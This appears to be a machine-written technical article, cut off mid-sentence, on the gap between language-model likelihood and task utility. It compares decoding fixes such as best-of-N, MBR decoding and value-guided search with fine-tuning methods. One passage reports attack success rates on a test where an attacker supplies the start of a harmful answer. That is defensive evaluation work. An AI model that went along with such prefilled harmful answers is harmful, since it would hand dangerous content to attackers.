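# Fixing language model misalignment with task utility: decoding-time fixes compared with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

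## What is being corrected when likely outputs are not useful ones?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a piece of text and gives every possible next fragment a probability. Developers train such models on huge collections of written text, adjusting them to make that text probable. People use the models to translate, summarise, answer questions and write programs, and they want results such as a faithful translation or a program that runs. Much of the time, the most probable outputs are also the ones that serve the task best. When they are not, the problem is called likelihood-utility misalignment.

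When a model's likely outputs are not useful ones, developers can train it further, which changes its weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its probabilities). They can also leave the weights alone and change the procedure that picks an output. The choice depends on where the mismatch comes from.

### From probabilities to an output

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In a simplified example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model has received the words "So long and thanks for" and there are only four candidates for the next token: "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. Some procedure picks one of these, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until it picks a special token that marks the end.

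The likelihood of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything that comes before it. For an input x and an output y of n tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If "all" has a probability of 0.44, and "the" has a probability of 0.77 after "all", the continuation "all the" has a likelihood of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Every further token multiplies the total by a number below one, so even a good long output has a tiny likelihood.

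Training uses the same probabilities. At each position in the training text, the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, about 0.82. If the model had given it a probability of only 0.08, the loss would have been 2.53. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. Throughout training, the model receives the true preceding text, never its own earlier predictions, a practice called teacher forcing. Aboulalaâ (2026) shows in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that minimising this loss is equivalent to choosing the weights that make the training text most probable. The objective does not refer to anything outside the text, so high probability means "typical, not correct", in Aboulalaâ's words.

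Decoding is the procedure that turns next-token probabilities into an output. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It is fast, but it can miss a very probable output that begins with a less probable token. Beam search reduces that risk by keeping several partial outputs. At each step, it extends each of them with every possible token and keeps only the K most likely results. With K = 1, it is the same as greedy decoding, and a K of 2 to 5 is usually sufficient (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). Both methods search for likely outputs. Sampling instead draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, often after a "temperature" setting has shifted the distribution towards the likelier tokens.

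Decoding practice varies by task. Beam search suits translation, where the input largely determines the output, but according to Aboulalaâ it has mostly disappeared from conversational systems. Jurafsky and Martin write in their textbook that practitioners do not use greedy decoding with large models, because the text comes out generic and repetitive. But *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, lists it as still widely used and cites Google's report on its Gemini models. Jurafsky and Martin probably have open-ended writing in mind, where variety matters more than in a test with one right answer.

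### Likelihood against utility

*Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment* (Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues, 2022), which gave the problem its present form, defines utility as a function that scores how good an output y is for an input x on a given task. For translation, the score might measure how closely the output matches a human translation; for question answering, it is whether the answer is right. An ideal system would return the output with the highest utility. Useful utility functions are usually hard to optimise directly, so developers train on likelihood as a stand-in, and misalignment is the gap between likelihood and utility.

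In their example, a fictional model finished training before Joe Biden became US president, and a user asks it for the shortest name of a US president. Greedy decoding returns "James" because "Ja" is the most probable first token. Beam search finds "John", the most probable complete answer. The correct answer is "Joe", which has a very low likelihood under the model. A better search therefore fixes greedy decoding's failure to find the most probable answer, but not the model's failure to give the correct answer a high probability.

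As a running example, suppose a model can translate a sentence in only three ways. Translation A is short and drops a clause, B is complete but clumsy, and C is complete and natural.

| Translation | Likelihood | Utility | Likelihood × utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

The most likely translation, A, is also the worst, so a decoder that always finds the most likely output gets a utility of 0.2. Sampling from the model gives an expected utility of 0.12 + 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.35. Both are well below the 0.8 utility of C, which the model can also produce.

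### Where the gap comes from

Josifoski and colleagues trace misalignment to three sources: training imperfections, distribution shift and utility drift.

Every model has training imperfections because the training set is finite, the optimisation is approximate, and the loss is not the true utility. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (Dinh and Niehues, 2026) describes a clear case. At each position the training text contains one next token, and the loss treats it as the only correct one, even where several would do. The probabilities must also sum to one, so if a sentence has five good translations, they have to share the probability, and each can look doubtful only because the others are also good.

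Distribution shift means that the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. Josifoski and colleagues give the example of mBART50, a translation model whose pretraining texts and test sentences may come from quite different domains.

In utility drift, the standard for a good output changes. OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 to continue web text plausibly. Someone who wants continuations free of toxic language is applying a standard that was not part of that training, and the training may have made toxic continuations of toxic openings likely. The question about presidents is another example, because the right answer changes while the input stays the same.

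### How far likelihood predicts utility

To test this scheme, Josifoski and colleagues ran several decoding methods on four generation tasks and compared the likelihood of each returned output with its utility. On closed information extraction, which means extracting every fact stated in a sentence in a fixed format, they expected only training imperfections. Most outputs matched the target exactly, and likelihood strongly predicted utility. On English-to-French translation, where there was some distribution shift, the correlation was −0.56 for beam search and −0.52 for greedy decoding, so likelier translations tended to score worse. On non-toxic text generation, the correlations lay between −0.10 and 0.10, so likelihood carried almost no information about toxicity. They concluded that decoding by likelihood alone is good enough when training imperfections are the only problem, and developers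 may as well keep beam search then.

Only one of the tasks had training imperfections alone, so the reassuring half of the conclusion rests on a single task. The translation figure also compares outputs for different sentences, whereas a decoder has to choose between candidates for the same sentence. Josifoski and colleagues therefore also compared the top five beam search candidates for the same input. For translation, likelihood and utility rose together among those candidates wherever the final output was good. For non-toxic text, the likelier candidates were sometimes less toxic, but all five were poor, so ranking them by likelihood could not produce a good output.

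More recent models show a different pattern. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, medicine, coding and instruction following. Across the questions within a benchmark, likelier answers were usually correct more often, and this correlation was strongest in mathematics. The exception was instruction following, where base models, which are trained only to predict the next token, showed negative correlations and models with further training showed small positive ones. This looks much like utility drift and its repair. But among repeated answers to the same question, the correlations were scattered evenly around zero, and only mathematics averaged above it. Likelihood can therefore help identify which questions a model handles well, but it is a poor guide for a decoder that must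 choose which of 32 answers to the same question to return.

### Is the model at fault, or the search?

Misalignment can be severe even with no obvious change of task. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built a search that is guaranteed to find a model's most likely translation, though it is too slow for practical use. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences for translation into German, and for 51.8% of them the most likely output was an empty translation. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures the overlap of short word sequences with a human translation and here runs from 0 to 100. Beam search with ten beams scored 30.3, and it did better because it missed the most likely output for 57.7% of sentences.

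The empty output can be the most likely one because a sequence's likelihood is the product of its token probabilities. Thirty tokens with a probability of 0.7 each have a joint likelihood of about 0.00002. If the model gives a probability of just 0.001 to stopping immediately, the empty output is more than forty times as likely as that good translation. Stahlberg and Byrne found that the empty output was the most likely one for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. They also ran exact search on part of the test set while forcing the output to have the length of the human translation, and it then scored slightly better than beam search, 37.9 against 37.0. Much of the misalignment in this system was therefore a length bias, and likelihood was a serviceable guide among translations of the right length. The result also means that the advice to trust likelihood when only training imperfections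 are present holds for likelihood combined with an imperfect search, but can fail badly for likelihood alone.

Stahlberg and Byrne thought the model was at fault because it fails to represent whether a translation covers its source, but Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed the decoding rule. They found that a translation model's distribution as a whole reproduces many statistics of human translations, and that beam search outputs deviate from them. The single likeliest translation holds so little of the total probability that they call it "essentially arbitrary". (No real translation of a long sentence comes near the 0.6 in the running example.) On this view, the knowledge is already in the model, and choosing the most probable output is the wrong way to extract it.

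Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, compared quality ratings of human and machine text with the text's probability. Good text tended to be about as surprising as language is on average, so text can be too predictable as well as too surprising. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports that probability works well as a minimum threshold for rejecting bad answers but poorly as something to maximise.

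The disagreement affects which fix to choose. If good outputs already have a reasonable share of the probability, a decoder can find them with a better selection rule. If they have almost none, as with "Joe", the decoder needs outside information and may still have to search for a long time, so the case for changing the weights is stronger.

### The other meaning of misalignment

In writing on AI safety, "misalignment" usually refers to a concern about what a system pursues, perhaps across many tasks and in situations its developers never tested. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects several definitions. Some apply the term to an AI system's goals when these are undesirable from a human point of view, and others to unintended behaviour caused by faults in the system's objectives. Likelihood-utility misalignment can occur in a system with no goals, such as a translation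 model that ranks the empty string first.

Misalignment with task utility is also much easier to measure than misalignment with intention. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that unless the intention is fixed independently of the outcome, almost any harmful result can count as unintended afterwards. A utility function fixes the target beforehand, whether or not the target is a good one, and anyone can check an output against it.

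Training on the wrong objective can cause misalignment in both senses, producing a poor ranking of translations or a system with unintended goals. Correcting the ranking does not necessarily correct the goals. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called the language-modelling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They were concerned about falsehoods and toxic text as well as unhelpful answers. Greater size did not solve the problem, since human raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with further training on human feedback to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

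### Two places to intervene

In the running example, a decoding-time fix leaves the likelihoods at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and adds a way to compare the translations, such as a scorer. If the scorer ranks them correctly, the system returns C and the utility rises from 0.2 to 0.8, but the scorer has to run again for every new sentence, and C has to be among the candidates. Training changes the likelihoods. If it shifts them to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the expected utility of a sample is 0.65, and a decoder that finds the likeliest output returns C without a scorer. Training requires data and computation in advance, however, and the changed model may behave differently on other tasks.

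Josifoski and colleagues studied only decoding-time fixes. They found that value-guided search and prompting, which both bring in outside information while the model runs, could repair much of the misalignment. They called fine-tuning the apparently ideal remedy but "often neither possible nor necessary". They left two forms of it for later work, training on data that better reflect the utility and optimising the utility directly with reinforcement learning. They also asked when it is better to put effort into new training data and when into decoding, but left the question open.

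## How do decoding-time fixes steer a model without changing it?

Decoding-time fixes don't change the model's weights, so information about which outputs are useful must come from elsewhere. A developer can write it as a rule, put it in the prompt, compare the model's outputs with one another, or use a second model to score them. These options differ in how often the system has to run each model and in which measures of utility they can use. BLEU, for example, cannot directly score the translation of a new sentence because it needs a reference translation to compare against.

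### Rules and penalties

Some bad outputs are easy to describe, so simple decoding rules can prevent or discourage them. Translation systems often enforce a minimum length, which removes the empty translations that Stahlberg and Byrne found, and text generators often penalise repeated phrases. Josifoski and colleagues group these rules with constrained beam search, which discards every continuation that would break a required format. For example, a system that extracts facts for a database can use it to consider only facts that fit the database's schema. A related method, NeuroLogic, turns requirements, such as a list of words that must appear in the output, into penalties on the search score.

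These rules need no second model and add little computation, but they can capture only what a developer can state in advance and a program can check. In the running example, a minimum length would exclude translation A, which drops a clause. Beam search would then return B, which is clumsy, and no simple rule separates B from the natural C.

### Prompting

A prompt changes the input, and with it the probability of every token that follows. If r is an instruction placed before the text, its effect on a possible next token v is

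d(v) = log p(v | r, text) − log p(v | text)

*PREADD* (2023) describes prompting as adding an amount d to a token's original log-probability. For example, an instruction that raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 adds ln 4, or about 1.39. The paper's method multiplies d by a chosen factor, which lets a developer strengthen an instruction beyond its normal effect. This requires the model's probabilities both with and without the instruction, so it roughly doubles the number of model runs. Ordinary prompting only requires processing a longer input, but simply telling a model what to avoid is often ineffective, according to *PREADD*.

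Prompts can also contain worked examples. Josifoski and colleagues asked MT-NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, whether sentences about sports were plausible. "Jack Eichel dunked the ball" is not, because Eichel plays ice hockey. The model got 38.9% of the questions right with no examples in the prompt, 57.3% with examples that contained only questions and answers, and 83% with examples that also spelled out the reasoning, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.

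The model's 38.9% accuracy without examples is low partly because 24.9% of its responses contained no usable answer, and the researchers counted these as wrong. About 52% of the remaining responses were right, roughly what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question. Plain examples therefore mostly fixed the format of the answers, and the reasoning brought most of the real improvement.

Josifoski and colleagues explain the result by saying that a good prompt repairs misalignment, making useful outputs likely so that greedy decoding can find them. Prompting did make the answers more often correct, and it raised their average log-likelihood from −2.472 with no examples to −0.17 with plain examples and −0.067 with reasoning. But the correlation between likelihood and correctness hardly changed, at 0.09, 0.07 and 0.11 respectively, so likelihood remained a poor way to tell correct answers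 from wrong ones.

### Best-of-N

In best-of-N, the system samples N complete outputs y₁, …, y_N from the model, and a scorer s rates each of them. The system returns the candidate with the highest score:

ŷ = argmaxᵢ s(x, yᵢ), for i = 1, …, N

This requires generating and scoring N candidates. Translation researchers call the method N-best reranking and often score with a neural metric such as COMET-QE, which takes only the source sentence and the candidate as input.

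Suppose the scorer in the running example is perfect and N is 4. The system returns A only if all four samples are A, which has a probability of 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. It returns C whenever at least one sample is C, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. That leaves a probability of about 0.53 for B. The expected utility is about 0.56, compared with 0.35 for a single sample. Sixteen samples would raise it to about 0.74, but it can never exceed 0.8, the utility of C.

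Best-of-N can return only what the model happens to sample, which is the main objection to it in Lin and Zhang's *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026). If the answer "Joe" had a probability of 0.001, a batch of 64 samples would contain it only about 6% of the time. Where good answers are more common, the gains can be large. Lin and Zhang tested Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and best-of-64 raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 92.8%. On the harder MMLU-Pro benchmark, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 52.5%. (Power sampling, a newer technique for reasoning tasks, uses no scorer and sharpens the model's own distribution instead.)

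### MBR decoding

MBR decoding also starts with N samples, but it compares them with one another:

ŷ = argmaxᵢ (1/N) Σⱼ u(yᵢ, yⱼ)

Here u is a metric that normally compares an output with a human reference, and each sample yⱼ replaces that reference in turn. The system returns the candidate that is most similar, on average, to the rest. Scoring every candidate against every sample takes N² comparisons.

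The method works when bad outputs are bad in different ways. Suppose A has a probability of only 0.35, and five other incomplete translations, each missing a different clause, share 0.25. B and C keep their probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. Say the similarity is 0.3 between two different incomplete translations, 0.5 between an incomplete and a complete one, 0.7 between B and C, and 1 between any translation and itself. With many samples, the average similarity to the samples is about 0.63 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.61 for C. A is still the most likely translation, but MBR decoding returns B because it has the highest average similarity.

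With the original probabilities, the same similarities give A an average of 0.8, and MBR decoding returns the worst translation. MBR decoding can use information spread across the model's distribution, where Eikema and Aziz argued the model's knowledge lies, but it cannot correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time. A scorer that reads the source sentence could correct such a mistake.

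MBR decoding has worked well in real translation systems, where no single output dominates. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021), Freitag, Grangier and colleagues used it with a neural metric, BLEURT. Human evaluators rated the resulting translations significantly higher than those from beam search, even though they had much lower likelihoods and scored lower on BLEU. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) compared several ways of generating and ranking candidates on four datasets. Reranking and MBR decoding consistently beat searching for likely translations, on both neural metrics and human ratings.

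With large language models, generating the candidates can take longer than comparing them, even though N candidates require N² comparisons (262,144 for 512 candidates). In *Quit While You're Ahead*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tried two published methods for reducing the number of comparisons, and neither made the whole process more than 5% faster on their 2024 test set. Their own method generates eight candidates at a time and stops when the best score has settled. With the kind of setting they recommend, MBR decoding ran 1.47 to 2.66 times as fast and reranking 3.43 to 4.12 times as fast, while most quality scores remained statistically equivalent.

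Stopping early helps because sentences differ in how much search they need. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, generated 1,024 candidates per sentence with several models. With a 2-billion-parameter translation model, about 60% of sentences reached at least 95% of their possible gain within 128 candidates, while many others kept improving. The model's uncertainty during a single greedy translation predicted fairly well how much a sentence would gain from search, but only weakly how many candidates it would need. Deciding when to stop during the search therefore works better than setting the number of candidates in advance.

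### Scoring unfinished outputs

Best-of-N and MBR decoding spend most of their effort completing outputs that they then throw away. A value model can guide the search earlier, because it takes an unfinished output and predicts the utility of the finished one. Value-guided beam search combines that prediction with likelihood. It scores each possible token yᵢ at position i by

score(yᵢ) = (α / i) × log p(y₁ … yᵢ | x) + (1 − α) × v(x, y₁ … yᵢ)

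where v is the value model's prediction and α sets the weight of likelihood. Dividing by i keeps the log-likelihood from growing with the length of the text.

The choice of α can change which output scores highest. If each translation in the running example is a single token and the value model predicts its utility perfectly, A scores highest with α at 0.5, B at 0.25, and C at 0.1. Developers have to tune α on examples, and the right setting depends on how far they can trust the value model.

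With B beams and K candidate tokens per beam, value-guided beam search makes B language-model calls per position, the same as ordinary beam search, plus B × K calls to the value model. It looks only one token ahead. Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play Go, looks further. Before it commits to a token, it runs a fixed number of simulations, each in three steps:

1. **Selection.** The search starts from the current text s and moves through the continuations it has already explored. At each point it picks the token a with the highest value of Q(s, a) + c × p(a | s) × √(Σ_b n(s, b)) / (1 + n(s, a)). Q is the value recorded so far for that token, and n counts how often the search has tried it. The second term favours tokens that the model finds likely and the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how much this counts.
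2. **Expansion.** At a continuation it has not yet explored, the search runs the language model to get next-token probabilities and the value model to get a prediction.
3. **Backup.** It uses the prediction to update Q for every token on the path that led there.

After the last simulation, the system outputs the token that the search tried most often, or the one with the highest recorded value, then adds it to the text and repeats the search. With S simulations, each output token requires S calls to each model.

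Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search*, compared these methods at a budget of 50 model runs per token. As their measure of utility, they used a metric that compares a translation directly with its source sentence. For English to German, beam search scored 83.40, value-guided beam search 85.10 and tree search 84.97. Sampling complete translations and returning the one with the best score, which is best-of-N, reached 85.11. Tree search did slightly better than best-of-N for English to French, at 86.31 against 86.12. When a system can score finished outputs directly, the more elaborate searches gain little over best-of-N. (The metric itself was imperfect, since it rated beam search translations above human ones.)

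### Why BLEU cannot score a new translation

A decoder cannot compute BLEU when a user asks for a translation, because there is no human translation to compare its candidates with. Leblond and colleagues call metrics like this "privileged" because they require information that is unavailable when the system is in use. The restriction is easy to miss because researchers evaluate on test sets that contain reference translations.

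During training, by contrast, every sentence in a translation dataset comes with a reference, so BLEU can serve as a reward. At decoding time, developers can use BLEU indirectly in two ways. They can use MBR decoding, which can compute BLEU between the model's own samples, or they can train a value model on sentences that have references and use its predictions on sentences that do not.

Leblond and colleagues tried the second route. They had their model translate its training sentences, scored each translation, and trained a network to predict that score from the source sentence and the translation so far. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network's average error in predicting BLEU was 0.112. Giving it the finished translation only lowered the error to 0.111, but replacing the source sentence with the human reference lowered it to 0.065, even with an unfinished translation. The difficulty therefore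 comes from the missing reference, and to predict BLEU well, the network would first have to solve the translation problem.

They then added a training procedure that passed on some of what a network with access to the references had learned. For English to German, value-guided beam search (27.17 BLEU) and tree search (27.47) still scored below ordinary beam search (27.75). For English to French, all three scored within about 0.2 points of one another.

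The 2022 experiments by Josifoski and colleagues look much more favourable because of the value models they used. To test how good a value model has to be, they built a series ranging from nearly perfect to nearly random. For translation, each value model mixed two BLEU scores for the partial output, one against the true reference and one against the reference for an unrelated sentence. More weight on the unrelated reference made the value model worse. Both searches began to beat beam search as soon as the value model was slightly informative, and with an accurate one, value-guided beam search found almost perfect translations.

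That result shows what a search can do with good guidance, but no deployed system could have this value model, because even its noisy versions use information from the true reference. The experiment on non-toxic text is closer to real use. Its value models were versions of a toxicity classifier saved at different points in training, which can judge a new text without a reference. Guidance helped there too, although the measure of utility was also a toxicity classifier, one that the value models were trained to resemble.

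Value-guided beam search usually did better than tree search in these experiments and used less compute. Each translation run took about 4 GPU hours, compared with about 40 for tree search. For non-toxic text, the figures were about 30 hours and 96 to 125. Neither method did worse than beam search, even with a useless value model, because the researchers first tuned the weights on 80 examples. Tuning set α, the weight on likelihood, to almost zero (0.01) with the best translation value model and to 0.75 with the worst.

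### Steering token by token

Chatbots have no single correct answer to compare with, so developers usually measure utility with a reward model, a network trained on human choices between pairs of responses. Many methods use one to adjust the probability of each next token. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives their common form:

new probability of v ∝ p(v | x, text so far) × exp(w × r(x, text so far + v))

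where r is the reward and w its weight. If w is zero, the model's probabilities stay as they were.

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applies an ordinary reward model to the partial text. At each step, the method takes the k most likely tokens, adds each one to the text, scores the k results with the reward model and adds the weighted reward to the language model's score. It then picks the best token or samples among them. This requires k reward-model calls per token. With k at 10 and a small reward model, a response took 1.9 times as long as with greedy decoding. On a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, the average reward rose by about 20%, measured by the same reward model that guided the text. GPT-4, used as a separate judge, rated the guided response at least as good as the greedy one in 64% of cases.

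Rewards stopped rising when Khanov and colleagues made the weight too large, and they suspected that a large weight favours short-term reward. The reward model was trained on complete responses, so its score for half a sentence may be a poor predictor of how the response will end. In Lin and Zhang's tests on Llama 3.1, ARGS scored 92.0% on ARC-Challenge, close to best-of-64's 92.8%. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its helpfulness at 8.12, barely above the unguided model's 8.03, while best-of-64 scored 8.67.

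Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, replace the reward on partial text with a value function V, the expected final reward if the reference model completes the text from that point. They train a network to predict V, either from the final rewards of sampled completions or by requiring that the value of a text equal the average value one token later, weighted by the model's probabilities. The method then samples each token in proportion to p × exp(λV), where λ sets the strength of the guidance. In the running example, again with each translation as one token, a perfect value function and λ = 5 would change the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.15, 0.34 and 0.51, giving an expected utility of about 0.61. The method needs only one scoring call per token because each call to the network gives values for all possible next tokens.

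In Mudgal and colleagues' experiments, token-by-token control did little for helpfulness, but a blockwise version worked better. It samples K continuations of, say, 16 or 32 tokens, keeps the one with the highest predicted value and continues from there. If the block is as long as the whole response, this is best-of-N with the value model as scorer. Shorter blocks let the system show the user text sooner and discard bad beginnings before finishing them. When response length was used as a simple test reward, six candidates per block did about as well as best-of-50.

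However, blockwise control did not match best-of-N on helpfulness or summarising, perhaps because the value model was not good enough. When picking which of two complete responses people preferred, the value model was right 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model it had learned from. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transfer Q* that the value function also assumes the reference model will finish the text without guidance, even though the guidance will continue. They instead estimate values from completions by a model that already has preference training, and report average rewards up to 1.45 times as high as those of Controlled Decoding.

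Later results also favour working in blocks. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), which balances several rewards at once, using four candidates per 16-token block gave a higher worst-case reward than best-of-16. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) tested whether such gains came from the value model. Choosing blocks at random gave lower accuracy at every budget than choosing them by value, even though the value model helped pick the final answer in both cases. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) varies the number of candidates from block to block.

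The table gives the number of calls for a 128-token response. A language-model call is one run of the model on one partial text.

| Method | Setting | Language-model calls | Scoring calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding or prompting | – | 128 | 0 |
| Beam search | 5 beams | 640 | 0 |
| Value-guided beam search | 5 beams, 20 tokens each | 640 | 12,800 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 50 simulations per token | 6,400 | 6,400 |
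| ARGS | 10 tokens per step | 128 | 1,280 |
| Controlled Decoding, by token | – | 128 | 128 |
| Controlled Decoding, by block | 6 candidates, 16-token blocks | 768 | 48 |
| Best-of-N | 50 samples | 6,400 | 50 |
| MBR decoding | 50 samples | 6,400 | 2,500 |

These calls differ in how much compute and time they take. A scorer can be much smaller than the language model. The 50 samples in best-of-N can run in parallel, whereas tree search must finish its simulations for one token before starting on the next.

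### Methods from 2026

A newer method by Lin and Zhang can reach responses that the language model would rarely produce through sampling alone. It uses the reward model's gradient, which indicates how changing a token would affect the reward. When the language model is uncertain about the next token, the method uses the gradient to choose one, then lets the model continue to the next uncertain point. It repeats this several times and keeps the segment with the highest reward. Lin and Zhang report especially large gains on a safety test in which an attacker supplies the start of a harmful answer. On that test, best-of-64 sampling still let 34.3% of attacks succeed, compared with 54.0% with no guidance. The method needs a reward that has a gradient with respect to the text, so it cannot use BLEU, even where a reference exists.

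Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, do without a separate reward model. They start from a model that has been through direct preference optimisation, a form of training on pairs of better and worse responses, and keep a copy from before that training. At each step, their method sets aside tokens that the trained model finds very unlikely. Among the rest, it picks the token with the highest value of

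log [p_after(v | text) / p_before(v | text)]

Suppose preference training changes a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.25, and that of the most likely token from 0.50 to 0.45. Greedy decoding still picks the second token, while this method picks the first, because its probability has grown by a factor of 2.5. The idea is that the trained model inherits habits from the earlier one, and that dividing by the earlier probabilities removes them. (The same kind of ratio, taken from two small models, can also steer a much larger one.)

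The method runs two models per token, so Berdoz and colleagues compared it with best-of-2. It won between 59% and 95% of the comparisons across six datasets and four models, as judged by a reward model. It improves on ARGS by needing neither a reward model nor k scoring calls per token. But its information about utility comes from preference training, so a developer can use it only after changing the weights of some model.

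## How does fine-tuning on utility-aligned data change a model?

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a new, smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input x with an output y for the model to imitate. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in the original training. Training makes the example outputs more likely, so if they have high utility, the model's likely outputs become more useful.

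Fine-tuning on utility-aligned data needs no gradient of the utility, because the developer uses the utility only to choose the examples. Suppose a metric ranks translation C of a source sentence x above translations A and B, and the developer keeps C. The optimiser then computes the gradient of log p(C | x), which exists whether or not the metric is differentiable. The utility could equally be a program's test results or a person's opinion.

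A developer can also keep every output and weight it by its score. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, write this as maximising the average of

r(x, y) × log p(y | x)

where the reward r is a fixed number attached to each example. If r is always 0 or 1, weighting is the same as filtering. In the running example, a model that learned perfectly from its own weighted samples would give each translation a probability proportional to likelihood × utility. The probabilities of A, B and C would change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.34, 0.43 and 0.23, and the expected utility of one sample would rise from 0.35 to about 0.47.

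### Where the examples come from

Chatbot developers usually start by fine-tuning on good responses written by people, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that these responses are slow and expensive to collect. For qualities such as tone or harmlessness, there is often no single correct response, and people find it easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

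Fine-tuning on human examples, where they exist, can be very effective. In *MBR and QE Finetuning*, Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023) started with an English-to-German model that scored 57.79 on COMET, a neural metric trained on human ratings. Fine-tuning on about 30,000 human translations raised the score to 60.95, and using only 5,000 raised it to 59.60.

Another option is to filter existing data. For their English-to-Japanese model, Finkelstein and colleagues ranked the available sentence pairs with a data-selection score and trained on the top 30%, or 8 million pairs. Filtering requires no new writing, but can only select from what people have written.

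The model can also generate the examples itself, with a scorer to select the good ones, so the developer needs only inputs and a measure of utility. A decoding-time fix such as best-of-N can produce training data this way.

### Training on the model's own best outputs

The basic procedure is a loop:

1. Sample N outputs from the current model for each input in a training set.
2. Score each output with the utility.
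3. Keep the best output for each input, or every output above a threshold.
4. Fine-tune on the outputs that remain, using the ordinary loss.
5. Return to step 1 with the new model.

Singh and colleagues used this loop on 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 introductory programming problems, keeping only correct solutions. With Google's PaLM 2 models, training on the model's own solutions worked better than training on human-written solutions. In each round, the latest model generated the data, but fine-tuning restarted from the original model. Compared with fine-tuning the latest model, this gave similar results on the target task and much better results on other tasks. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds, possibly because the models were overfitting to a small set of problems.

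Their method simplifies ReST, an earlier method that handles continuous scores by raising the threshold as training proceeds. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (2023) applied ReST to translation, and human raters preferred the resulting translations to those of a model with only supervised training.

On hard problems, the loop may produce no correct samples to keep. STaR, an earlier method, addresses this by showing the model the correct answer and asking for a solution that leads to it. When Singh and colleagues tried this, they got many more solutions that had the correct answer but faulty reasoning. A scorer that checks only the answer keeps all of these in the training data.

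### Putting best-of-N into the weights

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, worked out what a model should learn if it is to imitate best-of-N. Let P≤(y) be the probability that a random sample from the original model scores no higher than y, and P<(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs tie, their formula simplifies to

probability that best-of-N returns y = P≤(y)ᴺ − P<(y)ᴺ

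For translation B with N = 4, this is 0.9⁴ − 0.6⁴, or about 0.53. A model that imitated best-of-4 perfectly would reach the same expected utility, 0.56, with a single sample and no scorer. The formula depends only on how the scorer ranks the outputs, so rescaling the scores has no effect.

One round of imitation can make a model only as good as best-of-N sampling from the model it started from (*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, 2026). Repeating the process can improve the model beyond this limit, because applying best-of-N to a model that already imitates best-of-N is equivalent to best-of-N² from the original model. Two rounds with N = 4, for example, would match best-of-16. BOND therefore repeats the process many times with a small N. When Sessa and colleagues trained a summarising model, the versions with a fixed target of best-of-4, 8 or 16 stopped improving, and those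 with a smaller N stopped sooner, while the repeated version kept gaining reward.

One way to approach the best-of-N distribution is plain fine-tuning on the outputs that best-of-N selects. This minimises KL(best-of-N ‖ model), which is large when the model gives a low probability to something best-of-N would return. Training can lower this divergence by spreading the model's probability widely, including over mediocre outputs. The reverse divergence, KL(model ‖ best-of-N), is large when the model produces outputs that best-of-N would rarely return. Reducing it requires sampling from the model during training and using the kind of update used in reinforcement learning.

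BOND combines the two divergences. In the summarising experiment with N = 8, weighting them equally brought the model close to best-of-8 by both measures, while fine-tuning on winners alone produced lower reward. A practical version needs only three samples per prompt at each step, one from the current model and two from a slowly updated copy. Google used it to train its Gemma 1.1 models.

### Learning from better and worse pairs

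Fine-tuning on winners ignores the outputs that lost. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both. Each training example contains a better output y_w and a worse one y_l for the same input, and the loss is

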